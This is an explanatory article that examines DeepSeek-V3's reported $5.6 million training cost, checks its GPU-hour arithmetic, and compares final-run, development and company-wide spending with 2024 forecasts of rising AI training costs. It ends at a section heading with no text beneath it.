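# DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million training cost and forecasts of rising AI training spending

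## What did DeepSeek announce, and what had been forecast?

In late December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a large language model (an AI system that reads and writes text), and reported that training it had cost $5.576 million. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic were selling at the time. A month earlier, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Anthropic's chief executive had guessed that most makers of frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given date, were operating at around $1 billion, give or take a factor of three. Amodei thought they might pass $10 billion in 2026.

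A billion dollars is about 180 times $5.576 million. The gap is partly real and partly a result of comparing different kinds of cost, and people have argued ever since about how much of it each explains.

### What a training run is

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. V3 has 671 billion of them. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the model processes text split into tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It then extended the length of text the model can handle at once to 128,000 tokens.

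After pre-training, a model can continue a text plausibly but makes a poor assistant. DeepSeek addressed this in post-training, first training V3 on sample requests paired with good answers, then using reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Pre-training took well over 90% of the computing.

A training run is one pass through the training process. Before the run that produces the released model, researchers do many smaller runs to test designs, and some large runs fail. The final-run cost is the price of the compute (the calculation itself) used in the successful run alone. The development cost also includes the experiments, failed runs, data work and salaries. DeepSeek's $5.576 million is a final-run cost, and the company stated that it left out earlier research and experiments.

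DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. A GPU-hour is one AI chip, or GPU, working for one hour. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips processed a trillion tokens every 3.7 days, which comes to 2,048 × 24 × 3.7, or about 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. Amodei explained the cost of American models in the same way in an April 2024 interview, which the blog New Savanna (2024) reproduced. He said that chips times hours is in effect a sum of money, because developers commonly rent chips by the hour.

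The case for buying a billion dollars' worth of those hours rests on scaling laws, regularities that researchers have measured between the size of a training run and the performance of the resulting model. Increasing parameters, data and compute together improves performance along a fairly smooth curve. Amodei compared the three to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, which stops if you add only one of them. Because the curve is smooth, a developer can estimate in advance how much a larger run will improve the model. But each equal step in performance multiplies the compute required, so if one step needs ten times as much, two steps need a hundred times as much.

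A scaling law describes how performance improves with compute for a given way of building models. A better method shifts the curve, so the same performance takes less compute. This is algorithmic progress, and V3 was at least an example of it.

### From a hedge fund to a fall in share prices

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng and two university classmates founded in 2016. By 2021 the fund was using AI in all its trading strategies and had built a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, before the United States restricted the sale of such chips to China. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced a laboratory for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full breadth of human abilities. Three months later it made the laboratory a separate company, DeepSeek, which it owned and funded, with Liang as chief executive. In 2024 DeepSeek was small beside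 Google or OpenAI, but it had a wealthy parent company and several years' experience of running large computing clusters.

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its parameters and run it. It has a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each token. DeepSeek trained it on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips.

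Specialists immediately recognized the significance of the cost figure, but the stock market showed no comparable reaction. In *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, a blog note on the technical report, the programmer Simon Willison called the training cost by far the report's most interesting detail and concluded that a model of the 2024 frontier class now cost less than $6 million to train.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science, at a far lower price to users. Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app on Apple's US App Store, and on 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, dates the main price movements to 24–27 January, after outside analyses and figures on the app's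 adoption had begun to circulate.

Most people therefore first heard of the $5.6 million figure in connection with R1, though it is V3's training cost. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, and a later peer-reviewed account, which Taboga cites, put the compute for R1's reinforcement learning at about $294,000. Adding that to the V3 figure gives a little under $5.9 million, so confusing the two models barely changes the total. But it does obscure the timing, because the V3 figure had been public for four weeks when share prices moved.

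### What people expected in 2024

The most detailed public estimate of training costs came from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) studied 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most compute when it came out. They found that the cost of training such a model had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the most expensive, at $40 million. Extending the trend from there, they projected a training run costing about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

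The projection assumes that costs grow 2.4 times a year for the 3.8 years from March 2023 to January 2027. That multiplies them by about 28, from $40 million to $1.1 billion. The ends of the confidence interval give roughly $560 million and $2.3 billion. Even the low end is a hundred times the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for V3.

In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a summary for general readers, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) concluded that frontier training would become "too expensive for all but the most well-funded organizations". V3 seemed to contradict that expectation.

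Their definition of cost needs some care. Cottier and colleagues did not count what a developer pays for its chips. They counted the value the chips lose during the final run, plus electricity. Better chips keep arriving, so they assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year, and they approximated the cost of a run, before electricity, as:

value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

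Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly loss in value, written as a continuous rate. If a chip, with its share of the server and network, is worth $30,000, it loses about $1.10 for every hour of training. DeepSeek instead multiplied its chip-hours by a rental price, a method that tends to give a larger number. When Cottier and colleagues tried that method, they found almost the same growth rate, 2.5 times a year, but costs about twice as high on average, since developers usually own their chips or rent them on private terms.

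Estimates of GPT-4's training cost vary widely with what is counted. Cottier and colleagues put the final run at $40 million by their main method, and the purchase price of the hardware at $800 million. The Stanford AI Index, which Taboga quotes, estimated about $79 million from rental prices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said only that training had cost "more than" $100 million, without specifying what that covered (Fortune, 2024). The $800 million figure is more than 140 times DeepSeek's $5.6 million for V3. The $79 million figure, which is the like-for-like comparison, is about 14 times as high, and V3 was released after 21 more months of general progress.

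Executives expected costs to climb faster than Epoch's trend. Amodei made the most specific public forecasts. In August 2023 he suggested that a $10 billion model might exist by 2025. In an April 2024 interview, covered in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars*, he said current models cost about $100 million and those in training nearer $1 billion, and he expected $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. By November he expected costs of a few billion in 2025 and perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026, and he foresaw an ambition to build $100 billion clusters by 2027. Epoch's trend would not reach $10 billion until about mid-2029.

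Some of that difference is again a matter of definition, because $100 billion is the price of a cluster, which developers keep using after any one run. If the hardware cost 20 times as much as the run, as it did for GPT-4, the cluster would correspond to a run of about $5 billion. Amodei also led a company that had to raise the money for such runs, which gave him inside knowledge and a reason to make large sums sound normal. Still, he and the Epoch researchers agreed that the cost of the biggest runs would keep rising quickly.

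### Three quantities under one name

Arguments about "the cost of AI" in early 2025 switched between three meanings: the cost of reaching a fixed capability, such as GPT-4o's test scores; the cost of the most expensive training run anyone undertakes; and total spending on AI compute, including every developer's training runs and experiments and the chips used to answer users' requests.

The cost of training a model of a given capability can fall while total spending on AI rises. In a made-up example, a single developer spends $100 million in the first year to train a model of capability A and another $100 million on compute to serve its users. In the second year, better methods cut the cost of capability A to $20 million, and five newcomers each train such a model. The original developer spends $300 million training a new model that would have cost $1.5 billion a year earlier. Compute for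 serving users now costs $400 million, because there are more users and they make more requests.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching capability A | $100 million | $20 million |
| Most expensive run | $100 million | $300 million |
| Total spending on compute | $200 million | $800 million |

This outcome is not inevitable. If the five newcomers had stayed out, and the first developer had settled for capability A, trained its next model for $20 million and found no new users, all three numbers would have fallen, with total spending dropping to $120 million. The fall in the first row is consistent with either outcome, depending on how developers and customers respond to it.

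DeepSeek's figure is evidence about the first row. The forecasts from Epoch and Amodei concern the second. Epoch's does because its sample includes only the models that used the most compute, so a developer that matches the leaders with far less may not be included, leaving the trend line unchanged. Nvidia's sales depend on the third row. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a newsletter article from the weeks after the release, put the AI spending of DeepSeek's American competitors at close to $10 billion a year or more. An investor who sold Nvidia on 27 January because V3 had cost $5.6 million was using the first row to predict the third, assuming that companies able to do the same work with fewer chips would buy fewer chips.

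## What does the $5.6 million figure count, and does the arithmetic hold?

The $5.576 million figure is 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The GPU-hour count agrees well with outside checks. The $2 price was low for the market in 2024, and DeepSeek probably never paid it.

### From tokens to dollars

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the company split the total across three stages of training:

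| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

At 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 2,664,000 GPU-hours, which matches the pre-training line. Spread over 2,048 chips, that is about 1,300 hours, or 54 days, which fits DeepSeek's statement that pre-training took less than two months.

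The multiplication gives the published number exactly, which suggests that DeepSeek calculated its total from a typical speed instead of adding up the hours its chips were occupied. Such a total omits time lost to breakdowns. DeepSeek reported that the run was remarkably stable and that it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model. But *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the company's engineers, describes crashes and chip failures that often force costly restarts in long runs. If the cluster lost time equal to a tenth of the pre-training hours, the bill would rise by about $0.5 million.

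Context extension, the stage that taught V3 to handle long texts, took about five times as many GPU-hours per token as pre-training. It consisted of two rounds of 1,000 steps and covered about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pre-training total. Most of the difference is to be expected, because attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it, does more work per token as the text gets longer. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's training software, puts attention at 69% of the computation in a V3-style model for texts of 64,000 tokens, compared with 10–15% for short ones.

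The post-training figure is the hardest to check and affects the total least. Its 5,000 GPU-hours would occupy the cluster for less than two and a half hours. If the true number were ten times as large, the total would rise by $90,000.

### Do the GPU-hours fit the size of the model?

Anyone can estimate how much calculation a training run needs from the size of the model and the number of tokens. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. For each token, every active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations per active parameter per token. For V3's pre-training this gives:

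6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Pre-training took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, or about 9.6 billion GPU-seconds. Dividing the total number of pre-training operations by the GPU-seconds gives an average of about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip.

An H800 can do that comfortably. Its theoretical peak is 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, the figure Epoch AI uses in a comparison of companies' research and training costs. The peak is twice as high with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. DeepSeek did most of the heavy multiplication in 8-bit and kept some sensitive parts, such as attention, at higher precision. V3's chips ran at about 35% of their 16-bit peak, or 17% of their 8-bit peak. Chips in large training runs always fall well short of the peak because they spend time waiting for data. Epoch AI assumed in the same comparison that pre-training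 reaches 15–35% of the peak.

Zhao and colleagues later published a measured speed of 385 trillion operations per second, somewhat above the 340 trillion. Most of the difference arises because the rule of six leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another. Zhao and colleagues put the full requirement at 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion under the rule. With their figure, the reported GPU-hours imply 386 trillion operations per second, almost exactly the measured speed.

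When R1 made the cost figure famous, some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated it. An Epoch AI article on R1's training found no evidence of this. If DeepSeek had hidden GPU-hours, its chips would have appeared suspiciously efficient, but Epoch AI calculated that they ran at about 23% of their 8-bit peak, which is unremarkable. The true percentage was even lower, because the calculation assumed a slower version of the H800 than the one DeepSeek turned out to have used. The article's author was instead puzzled by why the run had cost so much.

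The likely answer is the traffic between chips. A mixture-of-experts model like V3 divides its work among sub-networks called experts. V3's experts sat on different chips, and each token had to go to eight experts in almost every layer. Epoch AI estimated that just sending tokens to the experts during the prediction step could take 11 days over the cluster's slower network. With the return trips and the adjustment step included, communication could have taken longer than the whole 55-day run if DeepSeek had not set up the chips to calculate while data was moving.

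William Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, made a separate estimate from the model's dimensions in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025). He arrived at 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, about 2.5 million GPU-hours and $2.9 million, and judged that his GPU-hours agreed remarkably well with DeepSeek's.

Some of that agreement is luck. Press assumed that DeepSeek did most of the training on passages of 32,000 tokens, when pre-training used passages of about 4,000, which raised the estimate. Press also counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, where the usual convention counts two, which lowered it. With both errors corrected, Press's formula gives about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, in line with the figure from Zhao and colleagues. At the speed Press assumed, 300 trillion operations per second, the run would need 3.4 million GPU-hours,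 about a quarter more than DeepSeek reported for pre-training. At the measured 385 trillion, it would need 2.6 million. The corrected estimate still supports DeepSeek's number, but only if the chips ran as fast as DeepSeek said.

Engineers outside DeepSeek have since come close to that speed. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports tests that ran V3's architecture in 8-bit on 1,024 H100s and processed 1,412 tokens per second on each chip, compared with about 1,540 on DeepSeek's cluster. At the slower rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.9 million GPU-hours, 9% more than DeepSeek reported. The comparison favors the outside engineers a little, because they had chips with faster links, forced the work to spread evenly over the experts, and used communication software that DeepSeek had released. They also timed a short test rather than training a whole model.

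DeepSeek's GPU-hour total depends on good engineering. Nvidia's *NeMo AutoModel Performance Summary* lists a simpler 16-bit setup that processed 865 tokens per second on each of 1,024 H100s. With that setup, pre-training V3 alone would take about 4.8 million GPU-hours and cost $9.5 million at $2 an hour. A competent team without DeepSeek's methods could easily have spent nearly twice as much on the same model.

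### What outsiders can and cannot verify

V3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can verify its size, and Epoch AI has checked it against the public configuration file. The model has 58 layers with 256 experts each, and every expert holds three grids of 2,048 by 7,168 numbers. That comes to 653 billion parameters, and the remaining layers and components account for the rest of the 671 billion. The number of experts each token passes through is also public, so the figure of 37 billion active parameters can be checked too.

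Independent groups can now also test training speed. In May 2026, MLCommons, the industry body behind the MLPerf speed tests for AI hardware, added a pre-training test built on V3 (MLCommons, 2026).

Nobody outside DeepSeek can confirm how many tokens it used or see a log of its GPU-hours. In his late January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei took the $6 million figure at face value but added in a footnote that nobody could be completely sure of it, because outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of tokens. Amodei ran a competitor and was arguing that DeepSeek had achieved less than people thought, so he had good reason to attack the figure if he saw a weakness in it.

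DeepSeek had a motive to understate the cost. Interconnects pointed out that a Chinese company short of chips because of American export controls would want to advertise how much it could do with few of them. The easiest figure to understate would be the number of training tokens, because pre-training cost rises in direct proportion to it. If DeepSeek had secretly trained on twice as many tokens, pre-training would have taken 108 days on the same cluster and the total cost would have been $10.9 million.

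There is no sign that DeepSeek misreported its token count or training speed. Epoch AI considered 14.8 trillion tokens normal for a model of this scale, and the details DeepSeek published in two papers five months apart are consistent. According to the technical report, each step covered 15,360 passages of 4,096 tokens for most of pre-training, and Zhao and colleagues gave the time per step as 19.926 seconds. Together these imply 272.8 billion tokens a day, which is the rate Zhao and colleagues reported. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days. This agreement makes a careless or exaggerated speed unlikely, but it cannot rule out a false token count, because the daily rate would be the same however long the run lasted.

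### Was $2 an hour a fair rent?

The H100 is the natural price comparison because the H800 has only two notable weaknesses relative to it. The H800's links between neighbouring chips run at 400 gigabytes per second rather than 900, and it is weaker in a high-precision format that language models hardly use. H100s rented for $2.15 to $4.44 an hour in the third quarter of 2024, depending on the terms, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) cites an index from the firm Silicon Data that stood at $3.06 in September 2024 and $2.36 in June 2025.

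DeepSeek's $2 was therefore slightly below the lowest of these rates for late 2024. Rents then fell towards it, and by March 2025 Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) were describing a buyers' market, especially for chips of the H100's generation. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the fall stopped because demand for H100s held firm in late 2025, when most of the industry had expected newer chips to drag prices down. In March 2026 H100s still rented for between $2.00 and $2.82.

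An H800 in China might have rented for less than an H100 because of its slower links. It might also have rented for more, since the United States had banned further sales to China in October 2023 and nobody could legally import new ones. Keeping the 2.788 million GPU-hours fixed and changing only the rent gives these totals:

| Rent per GPU-hour | Final-run cost |
|---|---|
| $1.50 | $4.2 million |
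| $2.00 (DeepSeek's assumption) | $5.6 million |
| $3.00 | $8.4 million |
| $4.00 | $11.2 million |

The $3 row is close to the Silicon Data index for autumn 2024. The $4 row is close to the price of renting on short notice, which few developers would pay for two months on 2,048 chips.

All of these sums are notional. DeepSeek wrote that it trained V3 on "our cluster", and Zhao and colleagues describe how the company laid out and deployed the cluster's network. Interconnects cautioned soon after the release that outsiders did not know whether DeepSeek owned or rented the chips. Either way, heise online's *DeepSeek* article described the $2 per GPU-hour as a hypothetical rental cost.

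For a company that owns its chips, Cottier and colleagues' method gives a cost of $1.10 an hour for a $30,000 chip. At that rate, V3 would have cost $3.1 million before electricity. Press assumed $10,000 per chip per year, or $1.14 an hour, and noted that full operating costs might add 50–100%, which would bring the hourly cost to between $1.71 and $2.28. So $2 an hour is a reasonable estimate of the cost to a company using its own chips, though it was a low rental price.

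The $5.6 million figure is credible as the price of one successful run, and is more likely to be a little low than too high. With 10% more GPU-hours for interruptions and a rental rate of $3 per GPU-hour, the run would cost $9.2 million. For the cost to reach $50 million at DeepSeek's own rate, the company would have to have used about nine times the GPU-hours it reported, which would have taken its cluster well over a year. Even SemiAnalysis, which called the "$6M" headline wrong, treated the sum as the GPU cost of the pre-training run. It objected that people had mistaken this one item for the whole cost of the model.

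## What did the figure leave out, and how much did DeepSeek spend in all?

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a total of $5.576 million, which excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". Including that work and a year's pay for the staff, V3 probably cost between $30 million and $90 million to develop. DeepSeek as a whole spent perhaps $500 million a year. These last two figures are built from outside estimates, some of which are weak.

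An ablation is an experiment in which researchers remove or replace one part of a design and retrain the model with everything else unchanged. If the model gets worse, the part was helping. DeepSeek ran ablations on several features of V3, including its 8-bit training, its method of spreading work evenly across the experts, and its training to predict several tokens ahead instead of one. Some of the test models had 16 billion parameters, about a fortieth of V3's size. Each comparison takes at least two training runs, and many tested ideas never reach the finished model.

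### What DeepSeek paid for besides the final run

V3's design came largely from V2, which DeepSeek released in May 2024. V2 introduced a compressed form of attention that reduces the memory a model needs for earlier text. SemiAnalysis wrote that a whole team spent several months developing this form of attention. V2 was a separate product, so it is reasonable to leave its cost out of V3's, but a newcomer would have had to do the attention research or copy it.

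DeepSeek also used a reasoning model from its R1 series to produce examples for V3's post-training. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and builds open models at the research institute Ai2, identified this model as R1-Lite, which preceded the R1 that DeepSeek built on V3's base model and released in January 2025. The earlier model's cost is unknown.

The cost of V3's data is also unknown. DeepSeek wrote in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) that V3's base model had learned only from web pages and e-books. Such text may cost little to collect, but cleaning it takes work. In mathematics alone, DeepSeek removed about six million texts that overlapped with test questions, to keep V3 from memorizing the answers. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company has also said that it obtains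 proprietary datasets from outside providers, but it is unclear whether any of them were used for V3.

Salaries are easier to estimate. Lambert counted 139 technical authors on the V3 report, and SemiAnalysis estimated the whole staff at about 150. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). At those rates, 150 people cost $15–30 million a year, about three to five times the cost of the final run. Senior staff would raise the total. SemiAnalysis had heard of offers above $1.3 million for promising candidates.

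Adding the purchase price of DeepSeek's chips to this list, as critics often do, counts some of the money twice, because a rental price of $2 an hour already includes a share of what the chip cost to buy. DeepSeek left out the chips' other working hours, only some of which went into developing V3.

### How much compute goes to experiments?

Lambert estimated that the experiments behind V3's pre-training used two to four times the compute that DeepSeek reported. At $2 per GPU-hour, that compute would cost $11–22 million. He based this on common practice and had no access to DeepSeek's records. A laboratory typically does thousands of runs with models of 1 billion to 7 billion parameters and uses scaling laws to predict which ideas will work at full size. It therefore spends little time on large runs that fail. Post-training requires similar experimentation. Lambert's team fine-tuned about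 1,000 models before it was happy with the method for its Tülu 3 model.

Better evidence arrived in January 2026, when two Chinese AI developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, sold shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on compute for research and development (R&D). In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared those sums with the estimated cost of the final runs behind the companies' released models. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million, 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, and 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024.

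These percentages are rough. Denain and Wu had to infer the cost of most final runs from estimates of the computation involved, an assumed chip efficiency and a chip rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models, the largest of which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. The OpenAI total comes from documents the company showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter's figures were still projections. Epoch AI also had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over. Still, final runs accounted for less than a quarter of R&D compute spending at all three companies, even though OpenAI spent over 20 times as much as either of the others.

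If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, its $5.6 million final run would imply $25–58 million of total R&D compute. Adding the final run to Lambert's estimate gives $17–28 million. The range based on company-wide shares is probably too high for V3 alone, because R&D compute also includes research towards later models and models that are never released. DeepSeek may also have needed fewer experiments than OpenAI, since a company behind the leaders can see which ideas have already worked. But the evidence for such savings is weak, because although MiniMax devoted a larger share to final runs than OpenAI did, Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

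Adding $15–30 million for a year's pay to the full range of $17–58 million for compute gives a development cost of roughly $30–90 million. That is about six to sixteen times the cost of the final run, and it excludes spending on data.

AI companies normally spend far more in total than they do on a model's final training run. SemiAnalysis gave the example of Anthropic, which spent tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had to raise billions to cover its other costs. It is therefore fair to compare V3's $5.6 million with the cost of another model's final training run, but not with a competitor's annual budget.

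### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

On 31 January 2025, four days after Nvidia's shares fell, SemiAnalysis published the most widely cited estimates of DeepSeek's resources. It believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. heise online listed 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 older A100s, or 60,000 chips in total. The H20, a version made for China, had far less computing power, so half of these chips were poorly suited to training.

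SemiAnalysis estimated the cost of this fleet in two parts. The first was $1.6 billion of capital expenditure on servers, or about $27,000 per chip. DeepSeek and High-Flyer would have spent that money over several years, and the equipment was still useful after V3 was finished.

The second part was $944 million for operating the clusters. This must cover several years and other running costs besides electricity, since Lambert put the power bill for a cluster of more than 10,000 chips at over $10 million a year, which suggests about $60 million a year for 60,000 chips. Developers' salaries were extra, heise online noted.

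If both sums cover four or five years, they come to between $500 million and $640 million a year. Lambert had guessed that a year of operations at DeepSeek cost closer to $500 million, with wide error bars because he did not know the cost of doing business in China. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Lambert cited a range of fleet sizes, 20,000 to 50,000 A100 equivalents, whose upper end came from Dylan Patel, who co-wrote the SemiAnalysis article.

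The size of the fleet is also uncertain. SemiAnalysis wrote "we believe" about the 50,000 chips and used "confident" only for the weaker claim that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs. It sells its detailed calculations to subscribers. It also wrote that DeepSeek had many more H20s on order, so some of the chips in the estimate may not have arrived when V3 was trained.

The H100s are the most disputed part, because the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell them to China. CTV News reported that American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had large volumes of them, and that Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek has confirmed only that it used H800s and A100s.

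The 50,000 figure looked better supported than it was because people kept repeating it. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said on television that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, which may have been a garbled version of the Hopper estimate, according to heise online. Amodei said the same in interviews, then corrected himself in his essay and cited SemiAnalysis for the mix of chips.

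### Was DeepSeek spending as much as its American rivals?

Amodei argued that DeepSeek's total spending as a company was "not vastly different from US AI labs". He valued the 50,000 Hopper chips it reportedly had at about $1 billion and guessed that the major American AI companies had only two or three times as many. He warned that nobody could be certain of the chip count.

The comparison works better for chips owned than for annual spending. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and another $1.8 billion on serving users. Together, these are more than 13 times Lambert's guess for everything DeepSeek spent in a year. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Amodei's company, Anthropic, spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on R&D compute. Counting Hopper chips also makes DeepSeek look better equipped than it was, because most of the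 ones attributed to it were less powerful H20s. So Amodei was right that DeepSeek's budget wasn't small, but it was probably much closer to MiniMax's or Z.ai's than to OpenAI's.

Everyone who challenged the $5.6 million headline had some interest in the matter. Amodei, a competitor, was arguing for tighter export controls. If DeepSeek already had tens of thousands of good chips, its success did not show that the controls had failed. SemiAnalysis sells research on the chip industry, and in the same article it argued that cheaper models were already raising demand for chips. Lambert builds open models and wanted developers to publish their data and code, which he said would make the low figure true for everybody. These interests don't make their main point wrong, since DeepSeek had already made it in the sentence saying what the figure excluded.

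### Why the fleet is not the cost of V3

Some accounts replaced the $5.6 million figure, which was too small, with one that was far too large. For example, heise online reported the $1.6 billion estimate under a headline about the development of V3. But SemiAnalysis had described chips in several locations that High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared for trading, research, training and answering users' requests, and V3 was only a small part of that work.

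Over a year, 50,000 chips provide 438 million GPU-hours. V3 used 2.788 million, or about 0.6% of that. If DeepSeek had only 10,000 chips, the share would be about 3%. If experiments are included at the top of Lambert's range, the total compute is five times larger, and the shares rise to about 3% and 16%.

The same arithmetic gives a rough ceiling on V3's compute cost. If DeepSeek had used all 10,000 of its H800s for a full year on nothing but V3 and the experiments leading to it, the compute would have cost $175 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That is about 30 times the published figure but only a ninth of $1.6 billion.

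Critics also made smaller mistakes about which stages DeepSeek's total covers. It includes the stages after pre-training, though the $10,000 for post-training clearly does not cover building the R1-series model that supplied examples for that stage. SemiAnalysis took the $6 million to cover only pre-training. Gregory Allen, in *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives, correctly said that the figure left out hundreds of earlier experiments, but wrongly said that it left out post-training too.

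### What did R1 add?

DeepSeek gave no compute figure for R1 when it released the model in January 2025. SemiAnalysis thought this was deliberate, because the true number would reveal more chips than the company's story suggested. The figure came out in September 2025, in the supplement to the *Nature* paper:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
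| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek made R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, by training V3's base model with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct final answers without showing it how to reason. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in the main paper that R1-Zero became good at mathematics and programming but produced text that was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and first trained it on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on selected answers.

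Press accounts often said that R1 took 80 hours to train on 512 chips. A Reuters report carried by CTV News, for example, gave "a total of 80 hours" on H800s. Those figures cover only the last stage in the table, which used about 41,000 GPU-hours (512 × 80) and cost $82,000. R1-Zero had already used the same number of chips for 198 hours. The 80-hour run accounts for 28% of the GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported.

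Like the V3 figure, the $294,000 leaves out earlier work. It excludes the cost of training V3's base model, the starting point for this training. It also excludes the trials that DeepSeek ran on A100s with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model before it attempted the full-size version.

Even so, the total is small. It equals 512 chips, a quarter of the cluster that trained V3, running for 12 days, or about 5% of V3's GPU-hours. Amodei had guessed in January that producing R1 from V3 was probably very cheap, and DeepSeek's figures support his guess. SemiAnalysis had expected the training to need a considerable amount of compute. The reported runs did not, but SemiAnalysis may still be right about the research as a whole, since the cost of R1's experiments is unpublished.

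### Did other companies bear part of the cost?

A developer can save compute by training its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI's terms of service forbid competitors from doing this with its models. SemiAnalysis wrote that some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI. If so, OpenAI had paid for part of the work behind V3, and the $5.6 million would understate the cost of creating such a model from scratch.

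DeepSeek says any such borrowing was accidental. In the *Nature* supplement, it acknowledged that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3's base model might have learned from them indirectly. It denied deliberately adding such text in the final phase of pre-training. Lambert pointed out that the accusation had become hard to prove because ChatGPT's answers were all over the web. Any model trained on recent web pages would have learned from some of them too.

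Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar performance severalfold, though probably not tenfold. That estimate is for deliberate distillation, in which a developer collects another model's answers for training, as Anthropic has since accused DeepSeek of doing with Claude. Stray answers on web pages would presumably help much less, and how much they helped V3 is unknown.

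### DeepSeek's costs at three levels

MiniMax and Z.ai revealed their spending because they were selling shares to the public. DeepSeek was under no such pressure. It had no outside investors until June 2026, when it raised about $7.4 billion, according to Li (2026), in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*. For the period when it built V3, the best available figures are these:

| Level | Best figure | Where it comes from |
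|---|---|---|
| Final-run cost of V3 | $5.576 million | DeepSeek's GPU-hours at an assumed $2 an hour |
| Development cost of V3 | Unknown; roughly $30–90 million | Lambert's estimate of experiments, other companies' R&D shares, and a year's pay for about 150 staff; excludes data and earlier models |
| Company spending | Unknown; perhaps $500 million a year | Lambert's guess, in line with SemiAnalysis's hardware and operating costs spread over four or five years |

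## Why did V3 need so little computing, and was it cheaper than the trend predicted?

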